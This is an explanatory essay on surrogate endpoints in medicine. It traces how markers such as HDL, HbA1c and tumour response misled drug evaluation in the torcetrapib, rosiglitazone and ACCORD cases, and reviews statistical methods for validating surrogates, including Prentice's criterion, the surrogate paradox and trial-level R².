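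The pattern of deaths within the torcetrapib group fits aldosterone as the explanation better than blood pressure. Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium fell (1.5% against 1.0%) and less common among patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mmHg (0.9% against 1.5%). But these comparisons are weak evidence, for the same reason as the CAST comparison between patients whose arrhythmias were easy to suppress and those whose arrhythmias were hard to suppress. Rader notes, for example, that torcetrapib patients with the largest rises in HDL had fewer cardiovascular events, even though the drug raised the number of events overall.

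The deaths from cancer and infection are harder to explain. Cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 in the comparison group. Infections killed 9 patients on torcetrapib and none in the comparison group. HDL plays some part in immunity, so Rader thought that blocking CETP might be responsible. Later CETP inhibitors raised HDL further without increasing these deaths, so chance or an effect specific to torcetrapib is more likely.

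Short trials had already shown the rise in blood pressure, but the usual way of weighing it against the better cholesterol readings favoured the drug. In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) applied the Framingham score, a standard formula that combines blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors, to 472 of the trial's patients. Over three months, predicted risk fell from 6.1% to 4.6% in patients on torcetrapib and hardly changed in those on atorvastatin alone. Adding a second or third conventional marker would not have exposed the problem, because the formula treats higher HDL as lowering risk.

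Artery thickening, a marker closer to the disease than HDL, was a somewhat better guide to torcetrapib's effects. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that in RADIANCE 1, a trial of 900 people with inherited high cholesterol, the drug raised HDL by 52% but did not slow the thickening of the neck arteries over two years. A second trial, of 752 patients, had much the same result. If these results had come out before ILLUMINATE began, they would have cast doubt on the drug's benefit, but they would not have revealed the deaths.

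Williams and colleagues also tried a risk score based on nine blood proteins, which they had developed earlier in other patients. After three months it was 1.08 percentage points worse on torcetrapib than in the comparison group, which they note is close to the actual increase of 1.2 points in cardiovascular events. But half of the patients in their sample went on to have an event, compared with about one in twenty in the trial. The score worsened by 1.55 points in patients with events and 0.52 in those without, so the figure for the whole trial would be nearer 0.6. The protein score did correctly indicate that torcetrapib raised risk, while the Framingham score indicated that it lowered risk. However, the researchers calculated the protein score for only one drug, years after they knew the trial's result, and several of them worked for the company that sells the protein test.

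Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, used human genetics to investigate which of the protein changes caused by torcetrapib might lead to disease. Six of the proteins they examined appeared to affect blood pressure. Torcetrapib moved four of them in the direction that would raise it and two in the direction that would lower it, which is little better than chance. The approach may become useful, but no one has yet shown that it could have predicted the harm.

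### A bad drug and a bad marker

Three more drugs that block CETP have completed large outcome trials, and none of them has torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

| Drug | Patients | Effect on HDL | Effect on LDL | Typical follow-up | Hazard ratio for main cardiovascular outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 18 months | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | negligible | 31 months | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
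| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 26 months | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −17% | 4.1 years | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

Dalcetrapib provides the cleanest test of whether raising HDL prevents coronary events, because it had few other effects. Patients taking it had about 12 mg/dl more HDL than patients on placebo. If the observational relationship were causal, that difference should have prevented about a fifth of coronary events, but the confidence interval rules out a reduction that large.

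Anacetrapib worked, but its benefit was only about as large as its effect on LDL would predict. It lowered LDL by about 11 mg/dl, which predicts a hazard ratio of 0.93, and the trial found 0.91. It also raised HDL by 43 mg/dl. If that had protected patients as the observational data suggested, the ratio would have been about 0.4. Merck, which developed the drug, decided not to seek approval for such a modest benefit.

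Evacetrapib is harder for this account to explain, because it lowered LDL but showed no benefit. Nurmohamed and colleagues argue that the investigators stopped the trial too soon. They note that anacetrapib took about three years to show a benefit, and that the laboratory method used for evacetrapib exaggerated the fall in LDL. The number of harmful particles fell by only 16%. Their explanation is reasonable, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a benefit of the expected size, but they were developing the next drug of this type and so had an interest in defending the approach.

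These trials show that raising HDL by inhibiting CETP does little or nothing for the heart, and that torcetrapib harmed patients through effects specific to that drug. Testing one drug could not have separated the two problems. If Pfizer had been the only company working on CETP, cardiologists might still be arguing about whether a CETP inhibitor without those effects would have halved heart attacks.

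Genetics provides a partly independent check. People inherit gene variants by chance, so carriers of a variant that raises HDL are a bit like the treatment arm of a lifelong trial. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomisation. In an influential 2012 study, carriers of one such variant should have had 13% fewer heart attacks. The study found practically no difference, with an odds ratio of 0.99 and a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11, as *CANHEART* reports. (For rare events an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks.)

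*Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* has since weakened that result. It examined the same variant with about six times as many coronary cases and found an odds ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.86 to 0.95), which is not far from the original prediction. This doesn't show that HDL is a valid surrogate, because a gene can also act by other routes, and this one changes the makeup of the HDL particle as well as the amount of cholesterol in it. But the genetic case against HDL now looks weaker than the case from the drug trials. The most useful genetic evidence concerns CETP itself. Variants that reduce its activity lower coronary risk by the amount expected from their effect on LDL and related particles, so little of the reduction can be attributed to HDL.

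Strong genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a drug will work either. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle whose level people largely inherit, and genetic studies have long implicated it in heart disease. In November 2026 investigators presented the first outcome trial of a drug aimed at it, pelacarsen, in 8,323 patients. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. Ray, a cardiologist who has led several cholesterol trials, still thinks the particle causes disease. He suggests that treatment may have to start earlier, last longer or target patients with higher levels. Any of these could be right, because genes act from birth, while a drug trial lasts only a few years and treats people who are already ill.

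Companies developing CETP drugs have changed markers. NewAmsterdam Pharma presents its drug, obicetrapib, mainly as a way to lower LDL, and its *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection from low CETP activity to LDL and not to HDL. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled trials with 2,884 patients and a year of follow-up. LDL fell by 38%, HDL rose by 140%, and patients on the drug had fewer cardiovascular events. But ConsultantLive reports that only 123 patients had any event. With so few, a hazard ratio of 0.8 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.15.

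PREVAIL, an outcome trial with about 9,500 patients, was designed to test whether obicetrapib reduces cardiovascular events. Patient.info gives November 2026 as its estimated completion date, and no result had appeared by early December. The European Commission approved obicetrapib for lowering cholesterol in September 2026 and required the company to submit PREVAIL's final results afterwards, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). The decision is easier to defend than one based on HDL would have been, because drugs that lower LDL by five different pathways have reduced cardiovascular events, as Ray says in Campbell's interview. But lowering LDL doesn't guarantee that a drug will help patients, since torcetrapib lowered it too.

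### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by making the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it reduced HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. It also causes fluid retention and raises LDL, either of which might harm the heart. No one has established that it raised mortality, though critics often cite it as a drug that improved a marker and killed patients.

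In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 rosiglitazone trials with almost 28,000 patients. The odds ratio for heart attack with rosiglitazone was 1.43, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, but its interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included 1, which would mean no effect.

These results rested on few events, with 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone against 72 in the comparison groups, and 39 cardiovascular deaths against 22. Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial and then combined the results, which was correct because the trials differed in risk and many put more patients on the drug than on the comparison. Simply adding up all the patients is misleading for the same reasons, but it gives a slightly lower heart attack rate on rosiglitazone (0.55% against 0.59%),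 and an effect that depends this much on the method of combining trials is fragile. Most of the trials were also short and not designed to count heart attacks, and Nissen and Wolski had only summaries to work from.

RECORD, a trial run by the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, was already under way. It randomly assigned 4,447 people with diabetes to add rosiglitazone to an older drug or to take a combination of two older drugs, and followed them for an average of five and a half years. In the 2009 report, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group died of cardiovascular disease or were hospitalized for it. There were 136 deaths from any cause on rosiglitazone and 157 in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.08). Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone, which doctors expected because the drug causes fluid retention.

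RECORD could not show whether rosiglitazone raises or lowers the risk of heart attack. The hazard ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which is compatible with both a useful reduction and a serious increase. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, which can affect the symptoms that patients report and doctors investigate. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined the case records and concluded that the investigators had mishandled a number of events, mostly in rosiglitazone's favour.

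In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other treatments, and the European regulator suspended it. The FDA then had researchers at Duke University reclassify RECORD's events without knowing who had taken what. They got much the same result as the original investigators. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of its restrictions, but by then few doctors were prescribing the drug.

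In 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues returned to the question with individual patient data that GlaxoSmithKline had since agreed to share. The data covered 33 trials with 21,156 patients and included heart attacks missing from the company's published summaries.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
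| RECORD, 2009 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) |

When Wallach's group added trials for which they had only summaries, the estimate for heart attack fell to 1.09. The clearest finding was again heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (interval 1.14 to 2.09). Both a modest increase in heart attacks and no increase are still quite possible, and the data on deaths are too sparse to conclude much from.

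Rosiglitazone shows how little a marker trial reveals about a drug's other effects. Millions of people took it over eight years before anyone raised a serious alarm about heart attacks. More than a decade of further analysis has not settled whether it raises or lowers the risk, so it is a poor example of a drug that improved a marker and killed patients.

### Lowering blood sugar further: the ACCORD trial

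One could blame the rosiglitazone results on the drug rather than on HbA1c as a marker. ACCORD, a trial funded by the US government, tested the marker more directly. Its investigators randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an HbA1c target of either less than 6%, about the level of a person without diabetes, or 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any of the available drugs to reach the target. After a year, HbA1c was 6.4% in the first group and 7.5% in the second.

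In February 2008 the NHLBI, which had also run CAST, stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years. By then 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio was 1.22, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46. This is much weaker evidence than in CAST, since the interval only just excludes no effect.

Non-fatal heart attacks fell by 24% in the intensive group, but cardiovascular deaths rose by 35%. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the trial's main measure, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths and had a hazard ratio of 0.90 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). Anyone looking only at this combined figure would have thought the strategy harmless and possibly helpful.

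No one knows why more patients died in the intensive group. Later analyses did not tie most of the excess deaths to hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which was the obvious explanation. About 10% of the intensive group had an episode serious enough to need medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. The intensive group also gained more weight. The investigators found no sign that rosiglitazone was responsible, although 91% of the intensive group took it at some point, compared with 58% of the standard group. However, patients were not randomly assigned to take the drug, so its effect could not be tested directly.

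Matthew Riddle and colleagues reported in 2010 that the patients at greatest risk in the intensive group were those whose HbA1c stayed high despite treatment. It may be that low blood sugar is safe and the harm comes from trying hard and failing to reach it. It is equally possible that sicker patients respond less well, as in CAST. Either way, reaching the target took several drugs at high doses, each with its own effects. For a strategy like this, "every other route" includes whatever doctors have to do to move the marker.

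Two similar trials reported at about the same time did not confirm ACCORD's excess deaths. ADVANCE, with 11,140 patients, lowered HbA1c more gradually, to 6.5% against 7.3% with standard treatment. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.06. A smaller trial in American veterans found a hazard ratio of 1.07, with a wide interval. So lowering HbA1c doesn't generally kill people. ACCORD's harm may have come from its particular patients and methods, and some of it may have been chance. But none of the three trials found that tighter control saved lives, as researchers had expected from the lower HbA1c.

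HbA1c is a much better surrogate for damage to small blood vessels. Among the ACCORD patients who had detailed eye examinations, diabetic eye disease progressed in 7.3% of the intensive group over four years, compared with 10.4% of the standard group. About 30% fewer patients in the intensive group began to leak large amounts of protein into their urine, an early sign of kidney damage. But protein in the urine is also a marker, and ACCORD did not show a reduction in kidney failure. An earlier British trial, UKPDS, found a 25% reduction in damage to small vessels, mostly because fewer patients needed laser treatment for their eyes.

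The difference makes biological sense. High blood sugar directly injures the fine vessels of the eye and kidney, so lowering it removes the main cause of the damage. Heart attacks mostly come from fatty deposits in larger arteries, where LDL, blood pressure and smoking matter more and blood sugar probably acts slowly. Lowering blood sugar then has only a small effect on heart attacks, which a moderate side effect can outweigh. This is why the FDA accepts HbA1c as a validated surrogate only for small-vessel damage. A patient might still reasonably choose tighter control to protect their sight, but a lower HbA1c doesn't show how that control will affect their chance of dying.

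### The 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs

The dispute over rosiglitazone and the deaths in ACCORD pushed the FDA to ask for more than HbA1c. Its guidance of December 2008 kept HbA1c as the basis for approving diabetes drugs, but told companies to show that a new drug did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The test used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

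- At 1.8 or above, the evidence was not good enough for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company had to run a further trial to bring the limit below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally did not need another trial.

Ruling out a smaller increase in risk takes a larger trial. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a trial with two equal groups needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of getting the upper limit below 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of getting it below 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events would require following 10,000 people for about three years. The two-stage rule let companies start selling a drug after ruling out an 80% increase in risk and look for smaller harms later.

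Over the following decade companies ran more than a dozen such trials, with well over 100,000 patients. None of the drugs turned out to cause the increase in heart attacks and strokes that the FDA had feared. But the trials found large differences between drugs that HbA1c had not revealed, as two of them illustrate:

| Trial | Drug | Difference in HbA1c from placebo | Hazard ratio for hospital admission with heart failure | Hazard ratio for death |
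| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013) | Saxagliptin | 0.2 to 0.3 points lower | 1.27 (1.07–1.51) | 1.11 (0.96–1.27) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015) | Empagliflozin | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower for most of the trial | 0.65 (0.50–0.85) | 0.68 (0.57–0.82) |

The two drugs had similar effects on HbA1c, but empagliflozin prevented heart failure and cut deaths by about a third, while the other drug increased heart failure. Judging by ACCORD and ADVANCE, lowering HbA1c by a few tenths of a point can't have saved that many lives. Empagliflozin makes the kidneys excrete sugar, salt and water, which probably reduces the strain on the heart. A related drug, dapagliflozin, later reduced deaths and worsening heart failure in a trial where more than half of the patients did not have diabetes.

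A drug's effects outside the marker can therefore help as well as harm, and a trial that measures only the marker misses both. In March 2020, the FDA proposed dropping the 2008 requirement because the trials had not found the danger they were designed to detect. Without that requirement, which was meant to catch another drug like rosiglitazone, the maker of empagliflozin would have had much less reason to run the trial that showed the drug saved lives.

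## How a surrogate endpoint is validated

A drug's effect on a marker does not always predict its effect on the clinical outcome, as with HbA1c for saxagliptin and empagliflozin. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have proposed several ways to test whether it does. These tests all need trials that measured both effects, so they can only examine treatments that researchers have already followed through to the outcome. A regulator, however, has to decide about a drug whose effect on the outcome nobody has yet measured.

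### How a marker can mislead

Fleming's warning that a correlate is not a surrogate was the theme of a review he wrote with the statistician David DeMets, *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). They explained the problem with diagrams in which arrows run from the disease to the marker and from the marker to the clinical outcome. In the ideal case this is the only path from disease to outcome, and the drug affects the outcome only by way of the marker. Four other arrangements can mislead a trial that measures only the marker:

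| How the arrows run | Error in a marker trial | Likely example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disease causes both the marker and the outcome, but the marker doesn't affect the outcome | Finds a benefit that doesn't exist | CD4 counts and the passing of HIV from mother to child |
| The disease leads to the outcome by several paths, and the drug blocks only the one through the marker | Overstates the benefit | HbA1c and heart attacks |
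| The drug works by a path that bypasses the marker | Misses a benefit | Gamma-interferon and bacterial killing |
| The drug also affects the outcome in a way unrelated to the disease | Misses a harm | Torcetrapib and HDL |

One drug can combine several of these, as encainide and flecainide probably did. The diagrams help researchers think about what could go wrong, but they don't provide a test, because nobody can directly observe the causal effects that the arrows represent.

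### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition. According to Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a marker is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. To check this in data, he proposed a criterion about patients with the same marker level. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it is

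P(death | marker, treatment) = P(death | marker)

Patients with the same marker level must have the same risk of death, whichever treatment they took. In a blood pressure trial, for example, patients with a systolic pressure of 140 would have to face the same risk on the drug as on placebo.

The death rate in each arm is an average of the death rates at each marker level, weighted by the share of patients at that level. Under Prentice's criterion, the death rate at a given level is the same in both arms. If the drug also leaves the shares unchanged, the two arms have the same death rate. A drug that changes the death rate must therefore change the marker.

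The reverse inference, from a change in the marker to a change in deaths, also requires that the marker predict death and that the drug's effects on the marker not cancel out. They would cancel if, for example, the drug moved some patients to a dangerous level and others to a safe one, leaving the average risk unchanged.

Prentice's example shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. For that to work, the "advanced" category must be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill. But women diagnosed with advanced cancer must also face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened, which requires a narrow category. A broad one would include many moderately advanced cancers, and screening might catch these earlier, when they are less deadly.

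Passing Prentice's test is weak evidence for a marker. The criterion requires a difference of exactly zero, but a trial can only fail to find a difference, and a small trial can easily miss a real one. The comparison also isn't protected by randomisation, because chance decides who gets the drug but not who ends up with a given marker level. Patients who reach 140 on a drug may have started at 160, while those at 140 on placebo may have started there. If their risks differ for that reason, the test can reject a good marker or pass a bad one.

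A marker that satisfies the criterion may still be a poor guide to how large the benefit is, because Prentice deliberately asked only whether there was an effect. Molenberghs (2002) points out that the criterion is exactly equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are yes-or-no variables.

Assuming that the criterion holds can even make a surrogate look better than the outcome itself. Begg and Leung's *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a proposal by Day and Duffy to compare breast screening schedules by the features of each cancer at diagnosis. Day and Duffy calculated that this would need much shorter follow-up and would estimate the effect on mortality more precisely than counting deaths. The extra precision comes from assuming that cancers with the same features are equally deadly under every schedule. If they aren't, the trial will give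 a precise but biased estimate.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Few markers account for all of a drug's effect, so the natural next step was to ask how much of it they account for. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, estimated the treatment effect twice, with and without adjusting for the marker:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

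The proportion of a treatment's effect explained by a surrogate is 1 if the effect disappears after adjustment for the surrogate. This measure was tried on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, the drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths, with an odds ratio of 0.77. After adjustment for each man's cholesterol at one year, the odds ratio was 0.88. The logarithm of the odds ratio moved from −0.261 to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about 50% of the effect.

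The 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, so the data were consistent with Prentice's criterion, but they were also consistent with cholesterol explaining very little of the effect.

The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Even if a marker explains the whole effect, such a trial has at best about a 39% chance of showing that it explains more than half. The chance rises to 92% when the effect is four times its standard error, but reaching that ratio would have taken about 13,000 men. To have a 73% chance of showing that cholesterol explained at least three quarters of the effect, the trial would have needed about 53,000 men.

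The measure isn't a true proportion either, because it can exceed 100% even with unlimited data. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate through the marker (a hazard ratio of 0.6) but raises it by another route (1.2). Its overall hazard ratio is 0.72, and the marker "explains" about 155% of the benefit. If the drug also has a helpful side effect that exactly offsets the harmful one, the figure is 100%, and the marker looks perfect. A later drug might share the harmful side effect without the helpful one, and no one could tell from the 100% figure that this was a risk.

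### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a drug can harm patients overall even when it improves a marker and improving that marker is good for patients. This can happen even with markers that meet several of the formal definitions of a surrogate. They called this the surrogate paradox.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three causes. One is a direct effect of the drug on the outcome, as with torcetrapib. Another is confounding, where something else affects both the marker and the outcome. In the CAST example, confounding made a harmless marker look dangerous, but it can also make a protective one look dangerous. In an invented population of 5,000 patients, the body produces a protective substance mostly when the disease is severe:

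| Patients | Deaths with the substance | Deaths without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 with severe disease | 240 of 800 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 4,000 with mild disease | 8 of 400 (2%) | 144 of 3,600 (4%) |
| All 5,000 | 248 of 1,200 (21%) | 244 of 3,800 (6%) |

The substance lowers the risk of death in both groups, but overall, patients who have it are over three times as likely to die as those who don't. A drug that eliminated it would look excellent in a trial that measured only this marker, but it would raise deaths from 492 to 660.

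The remaining cause VanderWeele gives is that the drug may change the marker in some people while the marker matters in others. Suppose the marker would be harmless in 70 of 100 patients and fatal in the other 30. Of the 70, 40 have the marker, and the drug clears it from all of them. Among the 30, the drug raises the number with the marker from 10 to 15.

| | Marker without drug | Marker with drug | Deaths without drug | Deaths with drug |
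| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 patients in whom the marker is harmless | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 patients in whom the marker is fatal | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| All 100 patients | 50 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The drug reduces the marker by 70% and raises deaths by half. Everyone who dies has the marker and dies of it, so the drug has no side effect that bypasses the marker. The marker never protects anyone, and it predicts death before treatment, since 10 of the 50 patients who have it die and none of the others do. The average fall in the marker comes entirely from patients who would have survived without the drug.

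This result arises because a hidden characteristic of the patients determines both how the marker responds to treatment and whether the marker kills them. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute this form of the paradox to unobserved confounders. It can occur even when the marker's average causal effect on the outcome is known, so better evidence that the marker causes the disease would not rule it out.

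Prentice's criterion fails in this example, as it should. All 15 patients who still have the marker on the drug die, compared with 10 of the 50 who have it without the drug. But investigators could see this only after counting deaths on the drug, and by then they would no longer need the surrogate. They would probably also mistake the higher death rate for a toxic side effect.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

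- Patients with better marker levels tend to have better outcomes, within each arm.
- The drug improves the marker across its whole range, so that the share of patients above any given level is at least as high on the drug.
- At every marker level, patients on the drug do at least as well as patients in the comparison group.

The example with 100 patients meets the first two conditions and fails the last. Researchers can check the second from a marker trial, but checking the last requires outcomes for patients on the drug. The conditions are stricter than necessary, so a marker that fails one may still lead to the right conclusion about the drug. Hsiao and Parast add in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) that checking the conditions in a finished trial is arguably pointless, because anyone with both sets of results already knows whether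 the paradox occurred.

Even an unlimited randomised trial cannot show whether the patients whose marker improved are the ones who benefited, because each patient takes either the drug or the comparison. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a wide range of ways in which patients' results with and without treatment could be linked, given the trial's data, and calculates what share of the variation in individual benefit the marker would explain in the least favourable case. This share shrinks towards zero if the data are compatible with the marker and the benefit moving in opposite directions. The precaution is sensible, but it may reject good markers for lack of evidence that no trial could supply.

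### Comparing effects across trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed a method that compares trials instead of patients within a single trial. Analysts collect trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, and for each trial they estimate the treatment's effect on both. They plot each trial as a point on a graph and fit a line through the points, usually giving more weight to larger trials. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it doesn't help predict it at all.

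Comparing effects across trials keeps more of the benefit of randomisation than comparing patients who happened to reach the same marker level, because the effects on the marker and the outcome both come from comparing randomised groups. A drug's side effects are also part of its effect on the outcome, so they show up as scatter around the line relating the two effects, provided the collected trials include drugs with different side effects.

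A single trial can't validate a surrogate endpoint. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any measurement that a treatment changes can be rescaled to match the treatment's average effect on the outcome. If a drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients and lowers a blood protein by 20 units, then dividing the fall in the protein by 10 gives the exact number of deaths prevented per 100 patients for that drug, even if the protein has nothing to do with the disease.

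A regulator can't tell from R² whether a particular drug will help. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect for that purpose in 2006. To allow for the scatter, analysts draw a 95% prediction interval around the line, the range where a new trial's result should fall. The threshold is the smallest effect on the marker for which the whole interval predicts a benefit on the outcome.

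Suppose that across many cancer trials the logarithm of the hazard ratio for death is, on average, half the logarithm of the hazard ratio for progression. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scatter around this line, the threshold is

log(threshold hazard ratio for progression) = −1.96 × *s* ÷ 0.5

The table assumes that the log hazard ratios for progression have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the trials.

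| Scatter (*s*) | R² | Threshold hazard ratio for progression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

With an R² of 0.69, a drug must cut the rate of progression by about a third before the regression line predicts any survival benefit. With an R² of 0.36, it must cut the rate by more than half, which few drugs do. Real thresholds are higher because the formula doesn't account for uncertainty about the line or about the new drug's effect on the marker.

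The threshold is often more informative than R², because R² depends on how varied the trials are. If the drugs in the second row had differed half as much in their effects on progression, R² would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.36, even though the line, the scatter and the threshold would be the same.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough trials. Analysts sometimes split one train into its hospitals and treat each as a separate trial. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives an eye-disease example with 190 patients in 36 centres, some of which had only two patients. Estimates from groups that small are mostly noise. And because all the patients were in a test of the same treatment, splitting the trial gives little idea of how the marker would perform with a different drug.

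Many statisticians regard comparing trials as the best available method, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) calls it the gold standard. The paper also points out that the method depends on untestable assumptions that published analyses often leave unstated. The most important assumption is that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones.

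### When patients and trials disagree

Individual-level surrogacy concerns patients within a trial, and analysts usually assess it by how strongly the marker is associated with the outcome after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level surrogacy concerns how closely treatments' effects on the marker track their effects on the outcome across trials. A marker can show strong surrogacy at one level and weak surrogacy at the other.

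In a hypothetical cancer, 40% of patients on standard treatment respond, meaning their tumours shrink. Five years later, 70% of responders are alive, compared with 20% of the rest, so overall survival is 40%. A new drug raises the response rate to 60%. If the extra responders survive at the same rate as other responders, overall survival rises to 50%. But if the drug shrinks their tumours without changing the course of the disease, only 20% of them survive, and overall survival stays at 40%.

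On the new drug, 53% of responders survive, compared with 20% of the other patients. Response is strongly associated with survival in both arms, but the drug's effect on response does not predict its effect on survival, because response mostly identifies patients who would have done well anyway.

A noisy marker can predict a treatment's effect well even if it predicts individual patients' outcomes poorly. One blood pressure reading is a poor guide to a patient's risk because blood pressure changes from hour to hour. The noise averages out over thousands of patients, so the difference in average blood pressure between two trial arms may still predict the difference in strokes very well.

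Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, report that strong individual-level and weaker trial-level results are common in practice. They studied the methods used for minimal residual disease, a measure of how many cancer cells remain after treatment. In April 2024 an FDA advisory committee backed it as a basis for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA has published no official threshold for validation, so one of the research groups behind the proposal set its own:

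| Proposed status | Trial-level R² | Individual-level odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated | At least one of two estimates above 0.8, neither below 0.7, lower confidence limit above 0.6 | Above 3, with a lower confidence limit above 1 |
| Reasonably likely | The same, but with a lower confidence limit above 0.5 | Not needed if R² passes |
| Reasonably likely, by the alternative route | No minimum | Above 3 and statistically significant |

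The alternative route is lenient. Tumour response in the imaginary cancer would qualify because its odds ratios are about 9 on standard treatment and 4.6 on the new drug, even though the extra responses saved nobody. This leniency is defensible for accelerated approval, where a later trial is supposed to check the benefit, but it means accepting an endpoint that is only a correlate.

Ge and colleagues also simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials, with 300 to 1,000 patients per trial, for which they knew the true values. When the true trial-level R² was 0.95, the main estimates averaged about 0.70, too low to pass. When it was 0.30, they averaged about 0.40. Estimates of the individual-level odds ratio were much too high throughout, averaging about 5.6 when the true value was 1, which means no association. The usual software could therefore lead researchers to reject an excellent surrogate at the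 trial level and accept a worthless one at the individual level.

These results may not apply to every analysis of this kind. The estimates of R² were more biased with 1,000 patients per trial than with 300, which suggests a problem in the fitting procedure or the simulation rather than a shortage of data. But regulators have already considered evidence from this method, so it matters whether the bias also occurs in real data.

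### How often surrogates in use pass

The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tested surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one study found a strong correlation with overall survival. A wider 2015 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues covered 65 trial-level correlations between cancer surrogates and survival, and rated 15 (23%) as strong, 16 (25%) as medium and 34 (52%) as weak. Strong meant a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of about 0.72, so some of the strong correlations could still miss the R² of 0.8 that the myeloma researchers set.

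A weak correlation with survival doesn't always mean the surrogate is bad. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease progresses, which reduces the difference in survival even if the drug works. Later treatments add more noise to the survival data. But meta-analyses often include only some of the relevant trials, and analysts can't be sure the missing ones would show the same pattern.

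For chronic diseases other than cancer, the main problem is a lack of published meta-analyses, which Wallach's group documented. At most 41% of the markers the group examined could have passed a published trial-level test. Many of the others are for diseases with too few completed outcome trials to fit a regression line.

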